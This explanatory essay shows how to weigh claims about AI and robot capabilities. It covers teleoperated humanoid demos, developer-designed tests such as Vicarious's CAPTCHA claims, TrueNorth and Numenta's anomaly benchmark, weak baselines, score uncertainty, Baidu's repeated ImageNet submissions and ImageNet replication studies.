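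Accounts differ on how much the operators did. Fortune wrote that the machines showed no true artificial intelligence. Bloomberg's *Tesla Optimus Bots Were Remotely Operated at Cybercab Event* (2024) cited people familiar with the matter, who said that employees elsewhere oversaw many of the conversations and gestures but that the robots walked on their own using AI. Bloomberg's account is more specific and seems more likely. Either way, Tesla had not advertised the operators, as Fortune (2025) noted. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has since insisted that a film of Optimus practising martial arts was "AI, not tele-operated". That may well be true, but Tesla's silence about the operators in 2024 makes such assurances harder to trust.

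The company 1X was more open. In October 2025 it began taking orders for NEO, a $20,000 household robot, and Joanna Stern of The Wall Street Journal tried one. Daring Fireball's *Joanna Stern on the 1X Neo* (2025) quotes her account that NEO took two minutes to fold a shirt and nearly fell over closing a dishwasher, with a person in a headset controlling it throughout. Morning Brew (2025) also reports that none of the tasks in the test were autonomous. The test was quite informative about the robot's body. The shirt took two minutes even with a person in control, so better software alone would not have made NEO quick.

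Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026) recounts how the technology reviewer Marques Brownlee noticed that 1X's launch video labelled two scenes as autonomous, one in which NEO answers the door and one in which it puts away dishes. Bernt Børnich, the head of 1X, replied that everything the video presented as AI was fully autonomous. 1X also tells customers that they can book an employee to guide NEO through chores it doesn't know. But labels inside a video are easy to miss, and the company's X post of the video, which had no label in its text, has had 69 million impressions. Many viewers probably thought they had seen a robot housekeeper.

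By 2026 the robot maker Figure had a credibility problem. Its videos and its chief executive, Brett Adcock, had given the impression that its robots were busy building cars for BMW, but Fortune (2025) found a far more modest operation. In May 2026 a skeptic, the robotics veteran Scott Walter, challenged the company to show robots working an eight-hour shift on their own. Adcock replied that they did so every day and promised a livestream, according to Robohorizon's *Figure CEO Claims 8-Hour Autonomous Shifts, Vows Livestream to Prove It* (2026). Figure then broadcast its robots sorting packages on a conveyor belt for far longer than eight hours.

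Some viewers still suspected teleoperation because of odd hand movements. In Bloomberg's *Robotics CEO vows no intervention in humanoids’ viral trial run* (2026), Adcock flatly denied it and explained that a robot raises its left hand out of the way every time it turns left for a package. Because the broadcast was long and unedited, viewers could check this explanation against hours of footage, but not whether someone was operating the robot from another room.

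Adcock claimed nearly 60,000 packages in about 50 hours, or three seconds each, which matches the speed the company gives for its robots. After the first 30,000, he had spoken of "zero failures", according to Humanoid Guide's *Figure AI humanoids demonstrate 24-hour sorting in livestream*. By the 3/n rule, 30,000 packages without a failure would put the failure rate below one in 10,000, but this depends on what counts as a failure. Adcock also told Bloomberg that the company was aiming for 90% success at flipping packages over so that a scanner can read the barcode, so the robots must still have been getting some of those wrong. "Zero failures" probably meant that the robots never stopped or needed rescuing. This is still a considerable achievement, but a warehouse manager would also want to know how often the robots flip packages correctly.

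Humanoid robots that boxed and danced were a hit at IFA, the consumer electronics fair in Berlin, in September 2026. Qué!'s *Los robots humanoides de IFA 2026 impresionan* (2026) reports that a person with a controller was steering nearly all of them. The next month, Token Runner checked ten of the manufacturers' own recent videos. Three, all from Figure, stated that the robot was acting on its own, and one was partly labelled. Five gave no indication, and the site could not check the last. In Hsu's *A skeptic's guide to evaluating viral humanoid robot videos*, Dipam Patel, a robotics researcher at Purdue University, advises people to assume remote operation unless the company or a research paper states otherwise. This default is sensible for household chores but too harsh for dances and backflips, which a robot may perform as a rehearsed routine with nobody steering, though such a routine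 doesn't show much judgment either.

### Familiar surroundings

Even an unedited film of a robot acting on its own may show a task the robot can do only in that room. Robot makers often fine-tune a system on the same task and objects that appear in the video. In *Where Autonomy Works*, a review for the research group Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain (2026) describe a robot from the company Physical Intelligence that put a key into a lock and turned it. The robot positioned the key correctly without looking at the keyhole, which suggests that its training had covered those locks. In another demonstration, a robot at Berkeley helped assemble an IKEA shelf, but a person drove all the screws, and the last plank had special handles for the robot to hold.

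Physical Intelligence writes in *π0.5* (2025) that the biggest challenge in robotics is doing even a simple task correctly in a new place or with new objects, rather than performing feats of agility. The company also published success rates for the series of difficult tasks that included the key, and the average was about 52%, which viewers could not infer from the clips.

A person who can unlock one door can unlock most doors, and viewers tend to assume the same of a robot with arms and legs. In Ars Technica's *The skeptic’s guide to humanoid robots going viral on the Internet* (2026), Jonathan Hurst, a cofounder of Agility Robotics, says that a dance by a robot arm may just seem cool, while the same dance by a humanoid leads people to assume more than they should. Rivière and Denain advise reviewers not to assume that a robot can cope with new surroundings unless its makers have shown it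 doing so.

### When a demonstration is good evidence

Demonstrations are still useful to engineers, because often nobody decides that an ability is worth measuring until a demonstration has shown that it exists. When OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2 in 2019, no standard test measured whether a program could write a coherent page of fiction. The announcement included a news story the model had made up about a herd of English-speaking unicorns, which conveyed what had changed better than the scores beside it. OpenAI also reported that the story had taken ten tries and that the model produced reasonable text about half the time on familiar subjects, so readers knew roughly what to expect.

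Rivière and Denain wanted to know how well robots could do 14 practical tasks, from cooking to inspecting underwater cables. Many of these tasks had no common test, so they collected demonstrations and graded them for reliability, speed and use in new surroundings. They also noted that, as of February 2026, nobody had demonstrated a general-purpose robot making pasta or a salad. Since robot companies are eager to show off their machines, this was decent evidence that none could.

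The start-up Vicarious likewise used a video to announce that its software could solve CAPTCHAs, the distorted-letter puzzles that websites use to keep out automated visitors, before it had published any test results. Such a claim is easier to believe if outsiders have some control over what the system has to do. If the audience sets the tasks, the developer cannot pick easy ones, and five successes out of five then mean a success rate of at least 55% on the sort of task the audience chooses. In Walter's challenge to Figure, an outsider set the length of the shift, but the company still chose the job, the belt and the building.

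Unedited runs help because they include the mistakes. At a 2024 conference, Cognition's Scott Wu showed a small game that Devin had built that morning from a list of speakers, in which players matched names to faces. According to AI Engineer, which ran the event, the first version left the names on the photographs, which gave away the answers. Wu conceded that the instructions might not have been precise enough. The audience learned that Devin could build a working website in minutes and that somebody would have to check it. The Liquid AI engineer's later experience was closer to this than to the Upwork video.

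The most informative demonstrations state the number of attempts and define failure. According to Rivière and Denain, a DYNA Robotics robot ran for 24 hours without human help and folded more than 850 napkins with a success rate of 99.4%. That is about five bad napkins, which is far more informative than a perfect clip. A hotel laundry could use the result to estimate performance on napkins, but not on fitted sheets. Figure has also moved toward this kind of reporting. In September 2026 it reported that its latest system succeeded on 56% of attempts in 30 homes it had never seen, according to Token Runner, counting any attempt where a person had to step in for safety as a failure. Without the new training method, the same robot succeeded on 9%. A film could have left out all of these failures. Figure still chose the tasks and did the counting itself, so the result has the problems of any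 test a developer designs for its own system.

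## Tests that developers design for themselves, and the dispute over image recognition

Figure's 56% success rate in 30 unfamiliar homes is a measurement, so readers can learn far more from it than from a video. But Figure chose the tasks and counted the successes itself. A custom test is one that a system's developer designs or chooses. Engineers usually trust scores on custom tests less than scores on shared tests, even when they don't doubt the developer's honesty.

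Nobody outside the company that designed a custom test knows how hard it is. A score of 90% means little if a ten-line program would get 88%, and often no rival has run the test, so there are no other scores to compare it with.

The developer also had a choice of tests. Imagine two equally good systems, each of which comes out ahead on any given test half the time. If the developer of one tries five reasonable and unrelated tests, the chance of being ahead on at least one of them is

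1 − 0.5^5 ≈ 0.97

and the developer can report that one without telling a lie. Usually the choice is more innocent. Engineers test a system on the problem they have spent two years adjusting it to solve, which is naturally the problem it is best at.

LeCun raised this objection against three brain-inspired projects of the 2010s, soon after vision researchers had come to favor his kind of neural network.

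### Vicarious and the CAPTCHAs

In October 2013 the Californian start-up Vicarious announced that its software could solve CAPTCHAs from Google, Yahoo, PayPal and others with success rates of "up to 90%" (Vicarious, 2013). It released a video but no paper.

Vicarious noted in its announcement that researchers consider a CAPTCHA scheme broken once a program solves 1% of its puzzles, since a spammer's program can keep trying. Vicarious's 90% far exceeded that threshold. In Scientific American's *Software Firm Claims Breakthrough in Computer Vision Will Lead to Better AI*, co-founder Dileep George also called CAPTCHAs "a stepping stone" to a general algorithm for vision. Nobody knew what success rate on CAPTCHAs, if any, would support that larger claim. Luis von Ahn, who helped invent the CAPTCHA and had heard about 50 claims to have beaten it, told the magazine that it was hard to determine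 how much better this software was than other work in the field.

John Bohannan, a journalist at the magazine *Science*, came closest to testing the software independently. According to Gizmodo's *Tech company claims “major breakthrough” in developing AI*, the founders offered him a demonstration over Skype after he called their claim "unsubstantiated". Bohannan sent them CAPTCHAs from the internet. The software solved one from PayPal immediately but failed on one with Cyrillic letters and another with a chessboard background. Three puzzles are too few to estimate a success rate, and the company had never trained the software on Cyrillic. Still, readers could not have known from the "up to 90%" figure that the software would fail on a chessboard background.

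LeCun called the announcement "a textbook example of AI hype of the worst kind" in a post that a member of another brain-inspired project's mailing list copied into the thread *Vicarious AI breaks CAPTCHA ‘Turing test’* (2013). He wrote that it is easy to claim success on a dataset "you cooked up yourself", because there is "no risk someone else will beat you." He advised journalists not to believe vague claims by AI start-ups unless they came with state-of-the-art results on widely accepted benchmarks, especially in image and speech recognition, where good benchmarks such as the ImageNet competition existed.

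George replied that the software solved 90% of a set of 10,000 puzzles from reCAPTCHA, Google's version of CAPTCHA, and promised results on standard benchmarks later. Anyone could now download the set. This was better evidence than the video, because a rival could run other software on the same puzzles. George said the company had collected the puzzles on 5 November. Because the exchange took place in late October 2013, they were apparently almost a year old.

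Vicarious soon compared poorly with Google on accuracy. LeCun had called Google's system for reading house numbers in street photographs far more impressive. Google's researchers applied a deep network built for that job to the hardest category of reCAPTCHA and reported 99.8% accuracy. But such networks needed a great deal of data. A summary of Vicarious's later work in *recursive cortical networks data* (2017) mentions a deep-learning system that needed millions of labelled examples to read one style of CAPTCHA. If Vicarious had something new, it was the ability to learn from a few examples, which a success rate alone could not show.

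*A generative model for vision that trains with high data efficiency* (George, *Science*, October 2017) reports in its abstract that the system beat deep networks on a difficult benchmark for reading text in photographs, with 300 times less training data. The company also released its code, according to RSIP Vision's *Computer Vision News* (2018). The published success rates on CAPTCHAs were lower than the 90% in the announcement. They were just over 66% on reCAPTCHA, 64.4% on BotDetect, 57.4% on Yahoo and 57.1% on PayPal, according to International Business Times' *Captcha Hack*. The puzzles and the amount of training may have differed, so these figures don't prove that the 90% was wrong.

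Four years later, Vicarious had answered much of LeCun's objection with a result on a test that others used, compared against the kind of system it claimed to improve on. It still had no ImageNet result, although George had told LeCun that the system also recognised objects. Reading text with little training data is useful, but it is a much narrower ability than general vision.

Scott Phoenix, the other founder, told The World (*CAPTCHAs are supposed to separate humans from robots online*, 2017) that the company had waited so that websites could update their defences. That is a good reason not to publish the method, but it doesn't explain the lack of a score on photographs, which would have been no use to spammers. In 2013 George had given Scientific American a different reason, that publishing papers is "very constraining" and encourages researchers to think only a year ahead.

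### IBM's TrueNorth chip

IBM's TrueNorth, introduced in 2014, is a neuromorphic chip, which means its circuits imitate nerve cells by sending each other short pulses instead of executing instructions in step with a clock. It has a million artificial neurons and 256 million connections. IBM showed it identifying people, cyclists and vehicles in street video, a task that IBM had chosen. The chip used only about 70 milliwatts, but engineers could not tell how its accuracy compared with that of an ordinary system. According to the blog post *Machine Learning As a Fashion Industry*, LeCun complained after a talk at MIT that neither TrueNorth nor a method from the company Numenta had done well on the standard datasets.

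IBM's team answered with test results in *Convolutional Networks for Fast, Energy-Efficient Neuromorphic Computing* (Esser, Merolla and colleagues, 2016). They got the chip to run convolutional networks, the kind that had won the ImageNet competition. A convolutional network passes small filters over an image to find features such as edges, then combines them in later layers. These networks normally use precise numbers throughout, but a neuron on the chip either sends a pulse or doesn't. The team therefore trained its networks on ordinary graphics processors with the chip's limits built in from the start, so that each neuron could output only 0 or 1 and each connection could have only the strength −1, 0 or 1. They then copied the trained networks onto the chip and tested them on eight standard datasets of images and speech.

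| Dataset | Best conventional result cited | Best TrueNorth network | One-chip network | Items per second, one chip | Power, one chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (objects, 10 classes) | 91.73% | 89.32% | 83.41% | 1,249 | 204 mW |
| CIFAR-100 (objects, 100 classes) | 65.43% | 65.48% | 55.64% | 1,526 | 208 mW |
| House numbers | 98.08% | 97.46% | 96.66% | 2,526 | 257 mW |
| German traffic signs | 99.46% | 97.21% | 96.50% | 1,615 | 201 mW |
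| Company logos | 93.70% | 90.39% | 85.70% | 1,775 | 172 mW |
| Detecting speech in noise | 95.00% | 97.00% | 95.42% | 1,539 | 26 mW |
| Speech sounds, boundaries given | 83.30% | 81.96% | 79.16% | 2,610 | 143 mW |
| Speech sounds, frame by frame | 72.10% | 73.46% | 71.17% | 2,107 | 166 mW |

The best TrueNorth networks came close to the conventional results and beat three of them, one narrowly. But most of these networks needed several chips, up to eight, and IBM could not yet connect chips, so the team simulated the multi-chip networks. On one real chip, the CIFAR-10 network made twice as many mistakes as the conventional one (16.6% against 8.3%), and the CIFAR-100 and logo networks were also at least eight percentage points behind. The small network that Krizhevsky and colleagues used to test one processing step in 2012 classified about 89% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 83.4%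 for one TrueNorth chip four years later.

The conventional results were also not the best on record. Researchers often enlarge a training set with altered copies of its images, such as mirror images. Esser and colleagues did not, and they compared their networks only with others trained without such copies. That makes the comparison fairer to their method, but it also means that "state of the art" does not refer to the best results achieved.

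William Dally, a Stanford professor and chief scientist at Nvidia, criticized the TrueNorth demonstrations in IEEE Spectrum's 2017 article *Neuromorphic Chips Are Destined for Deep Learning—or Obscurity*. He said that they used a very early form of deep learning and that any energy advantage disappears once accuracy is taken into account. People with conventional networks "get results and win the competitions", he said, while neuromorphic approaches were "nowhere close on accuracy".

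Nvidia sells the chips that TrueNorth would have replaced, so Dally was hardly neutral. "Nowhere close" is unfair to the results on house numbers and speech, but about right for CIFAR-10 on one chip. The team had not tried ImageNet, where the important competition was.

The energy question was harder to settle. The CIFAR-10 network used 0.204 watts to classify 1,249 images a second, or about 0.16 millijoules per image. The more accurate version used nearly eight times as much of the hardware, so it would probably have needed nearly eight times the energy. To tell whether that is still efficient, one needs to know how much energy a conventional chip uses to reach the same accuracy on the same images. Esser and colleagues did not report this figure, and Dally did not give one in the article.

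Others in the field shared some of these doubts. Steve Furber, who led a rival neuromorphic project at Manchester, told IEEE Spectrum that there was "no compelling demonstration" of a high-volume application in which the approach outperformed the alternatives. Chris Eliasmith, another prominent researcher, did not want to waste the public's interest on "toy problems".

IBM had a better reason for its next custom test. In 2017 its researchers connected TrueNorth to an event camera, which reports changes in brightness at each point instead of taking whole pictures, and so suits a chip that works with pulses. The standard image collections contain ordinary pictures, so they could not have tested this system. The review *Application of Event Cameras and Neuromorphic Computing to VSLAM* reports that it recognised ten hand gestures with 96.5% accuracy, using 0.18 watts. IBM also published the gesture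 recordings, and other neuromorphic researchers have since used them as a shared test.

### Numenta's method and its own benchmark

At MIT, LeCun also criticized hierarchical temporal memory (HTM), a method that the company Numenta based on a theory of the neocortex, the outer part of the brain. HTM learns sequences continuously by predicting what will come next in a stream of data and comparing the prediction with what arrives.

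Hierarchical temporal memory (HTM) did badly on still images. A small HTM network got about 91% of MNIST's handwritten digits right, or roughly 900 mistakes on the 10,000 test images, while the best methods make about 13. Larger HTM networks could apparently reach 95% or 96%, which is still poor.

HTM's defenders usually replied that it does a different job. In a discussion on Numenta's forum, *Has anyone tested Numenta on well-known benchmarks?*, one user compared deep learning and HTM to a racing car and a dump truck, which may have similar engines but use them very differently. The user wrote that HTM can learn a sequence after seeing it once, and asked how deep networks would do on HTM's problems.

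That is a fair question, but nobody can answer it until someone writes down the problems. Some of HTM's supporters recognized this in 2013. When LeCun's attack on Vicarious reached their mailing list, Ian Danforth wrote that they too needed replicable results on accepted problems and datasets. Jeff Hawkins, Numenta's founder, preferred to "under-promise and over-deliver" and was confident that time was on their side.

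Two years later, Numenta produced its own test, the Numenta Anomaly Benchmark (NAB), which Lavin and Ahmad (2015) introduced in *Evaluating Real-time Anomaly Detection Algorithms*. NAB tests programs that watch a stream of measurements and raise an alarm when something unusual happens, such as an early sign that a machine is failing. Lavin and Ahmad argued that existing benchmarks did not suit this job because ordinary accuracy measures give no credit for an early warning and a program that learns continuously has no separate training phase. NAB contained 58 files with about 365,000 data points, mostly real, including server loads, industrial sensor readings and social media traffic. People labelled the anomalies according to written rules.

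The scoring puts a window around each labelled anomaly. Only a program's earliest alarm in a window counts, and its value depends on its position y relative to the end of the window, which is negative inside the window and positive after it:

value = 2 / (1 + e^(5y)) − 1

An alarm near the start of the window is worth almost a full point, one at the end is worth nothing, and one long after the window counts as a false alarm worth −1. NAB then multiplies false alarms by a weight that depends on how serious they are. In the standard setting the weight is about 0.11, so about nine false alarms cancel one early detection. NAB then rescales the total so that a perfect detector scores 100 and one that never raises an alarm scores 0.

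HTM scored 64.7, compared with 47.1 for an open-source detector from Twitter, 35.7 for Etsy's Skyline and 16.8 for a detector that gave random answers. HTM also came first under the two other weightings that Lavin and Ahmad tried, one harsher on false alarms and one harsher on missed anomalies.

Numenta had designed the test and chosen the rivals, and its own detector won. It took some care to be fair, since it also tuned Twitter's program to get the best score it could. But NAB has no held-out test set, and Lavin and Ahmad set each detector's alarm threshold using all of the data, including the answers. They did the same for every detector, so this may not have favoured HTM, but it made all the scores better than they would be on new data, which is how a random detector got 16.8. The ranking also included only two serious rivals, both tools that companies had built to monitor their own services.

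Singh and Olinsky found that the benchmark's scoring rule was not clearly defined for every situation and that even the leading detectors were not good enough for practical use, according to *Anomaly Detection in Predictive Maintenance* (2021). In *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed*, Wu and Keogh (2020) criticised the benchmark's data and that of three other popular benchmarks, including one from Yahoo.

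Wu and Keogh showed that many of the problems are trivial, meaning that a single line of basic code can solve them. They solved 316 of the 367 series in Yahoo's benchmark (86%) this way. For more than half of the series, it was enough to flag any point where the value jumped by more than a fixed amount. They reported that one line of code also solves most of the Numenta examples. These results somewhat exaggerate how easy the problems are, because Wu and Keogh used the answers to find the best settings for each Yahoo series. Even so, matching such a simple rule is weak evidence in favor of a complicated method.

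Their criticism of the labels is more damaging. One of NAB's best-known files records demand for taxis in New York from July 2014 to January 2015. It has five official anomalies: the marathon, Thanksgiving, Christmas, New Year's Day and a blizzard. Wu and Keogh argue that the marathon anomaly was caused by the clocks changing that day, and that at least seven other events equally deserved labels, including Independence Day, Labor Day and a large street protest. A program that found only those other events would have scored terribly, even though it was working well.

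Wu and Keogh concluded that researchers should abandon all four benchmarks. They had a reason to be harsh because they were offering their own replacement, but anyone can plot the taxi data and check. Good data for this task is also hard for anyone to find. Their replacement covers only one measurement at a time, and *Benchmarking Unsupervised Strategies for Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series* (2025) still describes a severe lack of reliable test data.

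### Whether the rule is unfair to new methods

The blogger who heard LeCun at MIT found his advice ironic. By the blogger's account, convolutional networks failed to beat any existing benchmark during the two decades LeCun had worked on them, and people thought he was wasting his time. If everyone had followed his advice, the method that won in 2012 might not have survived.

Convolutional networks did have successes in those years. MIT Technology Review's *Teaching Machines to Understand Us* (2015) recounts that by 1995 LeCun had used the approach to build useful software at Bell Labs, although many computer scientists considered the underlying idea a bad one. Neural networks also held records on MNIST, though not on large photographs. *Critique of Paper by "Deep Learning Conspiracy"* quotes a later passage by LeCun, Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, which says that mainstream researchers had "largely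 forsaken" convolutional networks until the ImageNet competition of 2012.

A skeptic in 2005 would have been right that convolutional networks had proved themselves on digits but not on photographs, but wrong to conclude that they would never work on photographs. LeCun's advice to journalists is good for anyone deciding whether to believe that a system works now. It is a bad rule for deciding which ideas deserve research money, because a new method usually has to compete with older ones that thousands of people have spent years improving. Vision research came close to dropping its most successful method for this reason.

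The example of convolutional networks is also easy to overuse. People remember it because the method eventually succeeded, and they forget the neglected methods that never did. HTM has not had a comparable success in the years since. A developer who cites LeCun's long wait is asking for patience, which is reasonable for a research programme. Hawkins asked for patience and advised against making big claims in the meantime, whereas Vicarious had announced a breakthrough.

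### When a custom test is convincing

Custom tests are sometimes the only option, and some deserve a good deal of trust. Their most common weakness is probably the baseline, the older method that the new system is compared with. A developer who has to set up both has little reason to spend weeks tuning the older one.

McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, measured how often this happens in one field. Physicists and engineers use partial differential equations to describe things like flowing air and water, and have spent decades developing programs that solve them approximately. Since about 2016, many researchers have trained neural networks to solve them faster. The field has no standard benchmark like ImageNet, so each team mostly chooses its own equations and its own older program to compare with. In *I got fooled by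 AI-for-science hype*, McGreivy, who had been hopeful about AI in physics, describes trying it on real problems and being disappointed.

McGreivy and Hakim found 82 papers that compared the speed of a neural network with that of a standard program on fluid problems. The network did better in 76 of them. They then checked whether each comparison was made at equal accuracy or equal running time, and whether the standard program was an efficient one for that problem.

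Teams often broke the accuracy rule by comparing a rough, fast network with the slow, very precise program that had produced its training data. The standard program can also be run fast with less precision, because it divides space into a grid of cells and a coarser grid means less work. A coarse run can be hundreds of times faster than a fine run of the same program.

Of the 76 papers, 60 (79%) broke at least one rule, 2 were doubtful, and 14 made what McGreivy and Hakim considered a fair comparison. The papers with fair comparisons tended to report smaller gains. McGreivy and Hakim also repeated ten of the comparisons with a stronger baseline, and in seven the standard program beat the network. One network that had been reported as up to 1,000 times faster was 10 times slower, and another reported as 12 times faster was at least 35 times slower. The network in the most cited paper was still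 faster, but by a factor of 7 instead of 1,000.

These are the judgments of two people, and they cover only fluid problems and papers published by April 2023. But McGreivy and Hakim gave papers the benefit of the doubt when they were unsure, and the ten repeated comparisons don't depend on opinion. They attribute part of the problem to a lack of expertise, since choosing the best standard program for an equation is difficult even for specialists, and many machine-learning researchers are not specialists. But they attribute much of it to researchers' freedom to choose what to test and report, combined with a bias towards positive results. They describe the researchers as well-intentioned, but point out that prestigious journals and conferences are more likely to accept positive results.

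McGreivy and Hakim also looked at what researchers do when a speed comparison would go against them. They took 60 papers on a type of neural network known in the field to be slower than standard programs at these problems, and found that only 7 mentioned relative speed anywhere. They contrast these with the 76 papers that reported a speed advantage, 61 of which did so in the abstract. The contrast is somewhat lopsided, because a paper had to report a speed comparison to be among the 76. Even so, 7 in 60 is very few for a field whose main selling point is speed, and it suggests that the missing scores are mostly bad ones, as the disclosure argument predicts.

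A reader of a custom test should therefore check the older method most carefully. The comparison is more convincing if the developer has run several strong older methods, explained why they are strong and, better still, asked specialists in those methods to set them up. This problem did not arise on ImageNet in 2012, because the losing teams had built their own entries and had good reason to make them strong.

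The developer should also release the data. Wu and Keogh could find the mistakes in the taxi labels only because Numenta had published the labels, and Numenta deserves some credit for that. Wu and Keogh note that many anomaly detection papers report results on private data without showing a single plot of it, so outsiders can't tell whether those labels are any better.

The scoring rule should be fixed before anyone sees the results, since small choices in it can decide the winner. One such choice is NAB's weight of 0.11 for a false alarm. Lavin and Ahmad reduced this concern by publishing results under three weightings and letting users set their own. McGreivy and Hakim suggest that journals review an experiment's design in advance and promise to publish the outcome, good or bad.

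Finally, the developer needs a good reason for not using a shared test. IBM had a good reason for gestures seen through an event camera, and Numenta had a fairly good one for early warnings. Vicarious had a weak one, since researchers already had shared tests for reading text in photographs, such as the 2011 house-number collection that IBM's team later used.

A good custom test may become a shared one if other people start to use it. Numenta invited outsiders to submit detectors to NAB, and a detector called ARTime now leads Numenta's published scoreboard with 74.9, ahead of Numenta's own HTM at about 70. LeCun's complaint that nobody else can beat a company on its own dataset therefore no longer applies to NAB, though this doesn't settle whether the taxi labels are sound. No rival seems to have used Vicarious's 10,000 puzzles.

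## What a score on a shared test establishes

Readers of a score on a shared test usually want to know how often the system would be right on other questions of the same kind, or whether it is better than a rival. Scores are fairly good evidence about which of two systems is better, provided the gap is large enough, but much poorer evidence about how often a system will be right on questions outside the test.

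### How much of a score is luck

The questions on a test are a small sample of those its designers could have asked, and with a different sample the same system would have scored slightly differently. The standard error measures the typical size of this variation. For a system that gets a share p of n questions right, it is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

A model called SubQ solved 409 of the 500 coding tasks in a test, a score of 81.8%. The standard error is √(0.818 × 0.182 / 500) ≈ 0.017, or 1.7 percentage points. A score is usually within two standard errors of what the system would get on an unlimited supply of similar tasks, so SubQ would probably score between 78% and 85% on those.

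Suppose a rival scores 80.8%, or 404 tasks. That score has a standard error of about 1.8 points, and the standard error of the difference between two independent scores is √(1.7² + 1.8²) ≈ 2.5 points. Two equally good systems would score at least one point apart about 70% of the time, so the one-point lead is weak evidence that either system is better. Halving the standard error takes four times as many tasks, and a one-point lead would not reach two standard errors until the test had about 12,000 tasks.

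The systems attempted the same 500 tasks and probably solved mostly the same ones, but this calculation treats them as if each had taken a different test. Tasks that both solved or both failed don't show which is better. Suppose both systems solved 395 tasks, the leader alone solved another 14, and the rival alone solved another 9. If the systems are equally good, each of these 23 tasks is like a coin toss, and the standard error of the lead is √23 ≈ 4.8 tasks, or about 1 point instead of 2.5.

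The lead of five tasks is still unconvincing, since 23 tosses of a fair coin give a split at least as uneven as 14 to 9 about 40% of the time. If the leader had solved everything the rival did and five tasks more, the split would be 5 to 0, and five tosses give a split that uneven only about 6% of the time. The published scores would be 81.8% and 80.8% in both cases, so readers can judge the lead much better when a developer releases the result on every task than when it releases only the total.

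*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

AI agents' results on the same task also vary from run to run. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) reports that only 79% of single test runs gave the same verdict under three different random seeds, the numbers that set a program's random choices. Scores averaged over many tasks were much steadier, with a correlation of at least 0.98 between seeds. Repeating each task reduces this random variation, but it can't make up for a test with too few tasks.

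### Baidu's 200 submissions

The standard error assumes that the developer ran the test once. A developer who runs it many times and reports the best result is partly reporting good luck. For this reason, the organisers of the ImageNet competition let each team submit answers to the scoring server at most twice a week.

In May 2015, researchers at the Chinese search company Baidu reported a top-5 error rate of 4.58%, lower than Google's 4.82%. In June, the test's organisers announced that the team had used at least 30 accounts to submit at least 200 times in under six months, including more than 40 submissions in five days in March. They warned that the results might not be comparable with those of other teams and asked the team not to submit again for 12 months. The team apologised, and Baidu later fired its lead researcher.

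Baidu's extra submissions could have improved its best score by chance. On 100,000 images, an error rate near 5% has a standard error of about 0.07 points. Among 200 equally good and unrelated entries, the lowest measured error rate would, on average, be about 0.19 points below the true rate, which is most of Baidu's 0.24-point lead over Google. This probably overstates the effect, because entries from one team share most of their mistakes. The 48 or so submissions that the rules allowed over the same period could have gained about 0.15 points in the same way, so breaking the rules added little to what Baidu could gain by picking its luckiest entry.

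Using each score to adjust the next entry can inflate results more than submitting many entries and keeping the best. Suppose a cheat submits 200 sheets of random answers to a test of 1,000 yes-or-no questions without reading the questions. The best sheet will score about 54%. If the cheat then reverses every answer on the sheets that scored below 50% and answers each question by majority vote among the 200 sheets, the resulting sheet will score about 64% on this test and 50% on any other.

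Baidu's engineers were improving a real network rather than guessing, but adjusting a system in response to its test score can cause some of the same inflation. A large test offers some protection, since the cheat's trick would reach only about 51% on 100,000 yes-or-no questions.

### New photographs for old tests

For years, most vision researchers had been doing a milder version of what Baidu did. They developed their systems on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, whose labels are public, and reported scores on the same images. CIFAR-10's test images and labels were also public. By the late 2010s, it was reasonable to suspect that much of a decade's progress came from adapting to those particular photographs.

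Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, tested this by building new test sets for CIFAR-10 (2,000 images) and ImageNet (10,000 images). They took new pictures from the original sources, which for ImageNet meant the photo site Flickr and uploads from a similar period. Mechanical Turk workers labelled the ImageNet pictures using the original instructions, and two of the researchers labelled the CIFAR-10 pictures, as students had done for the original set. They then ran a wide range of published models on the old and new images.

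Every model's accuracy fell, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet. The best CIFAR-10 model went from 98.4% to 95.5%. The ImageNet figures below are for top-1 accuracy, which counts only a model's first guess, and the ranks are out of all the ImageNet models tested.

| Model | Original images | New images | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
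| NASNet | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |
| Fisher vectors (older, hand-designed features) | 35.1% | 24.1% | 65 | 65 |

The order hardly changed. Recht and colleagues fitted a straight line to the ImageNet results:

new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2

By this formula, a model that scores 80% on the old images scores about 68.6% on the new ones, and a model that scores 70% scores about 57.5%, so the 10-point lead grows to about 11 points.

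Chance can't explain the drop, since with 10,000 images it shifts a score by only about a point either way. Tuning to the old test images doesn't explain it well either. The latest models had gone through the most rounds of tuning, so they should have lost the most, but they lost slightly less than the older ones. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new photographs were a little harder. When they built a test set from only the easiest of their candidate pictures, the models scored almost exactly what they had on the original test.

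Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced most of the added difficulty to how the replication filtered its pictures. Each candidate picture has a selection frequency, the share of workers who agree that it shows the class in question, and the replication tried to choose pictures whose frequencies matched those of the old images. But a frequency based on a few workers is noisy, so a doubtful picture can get a high one by luck. After Engstrom and colleagues measured the frequencies again and corrected for this bias, only about 3.6 of the 11.7 points remained unexplained. A difference in filtering that few readers would notice had therefore lowered every model's score by several points.

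A shared test therefore supports a comparison between models much better than an absolute claim about one of them. PNASNet still easily beat AlexNet on the new photographs, but its accuracy fell well below 83%. Freiesleben and Zezulka reach the same conclusion from later work. In one study, 16 models ranked in almost exactly the same order on other image tasks as on ImageNet. On two newer collections, LAIONet and ImageNot, accuracy again fell a long way but the rankings held. Six methods that had raised scores on ImageNet brought similar gains when researchers trained them from scratch on ImageNot.

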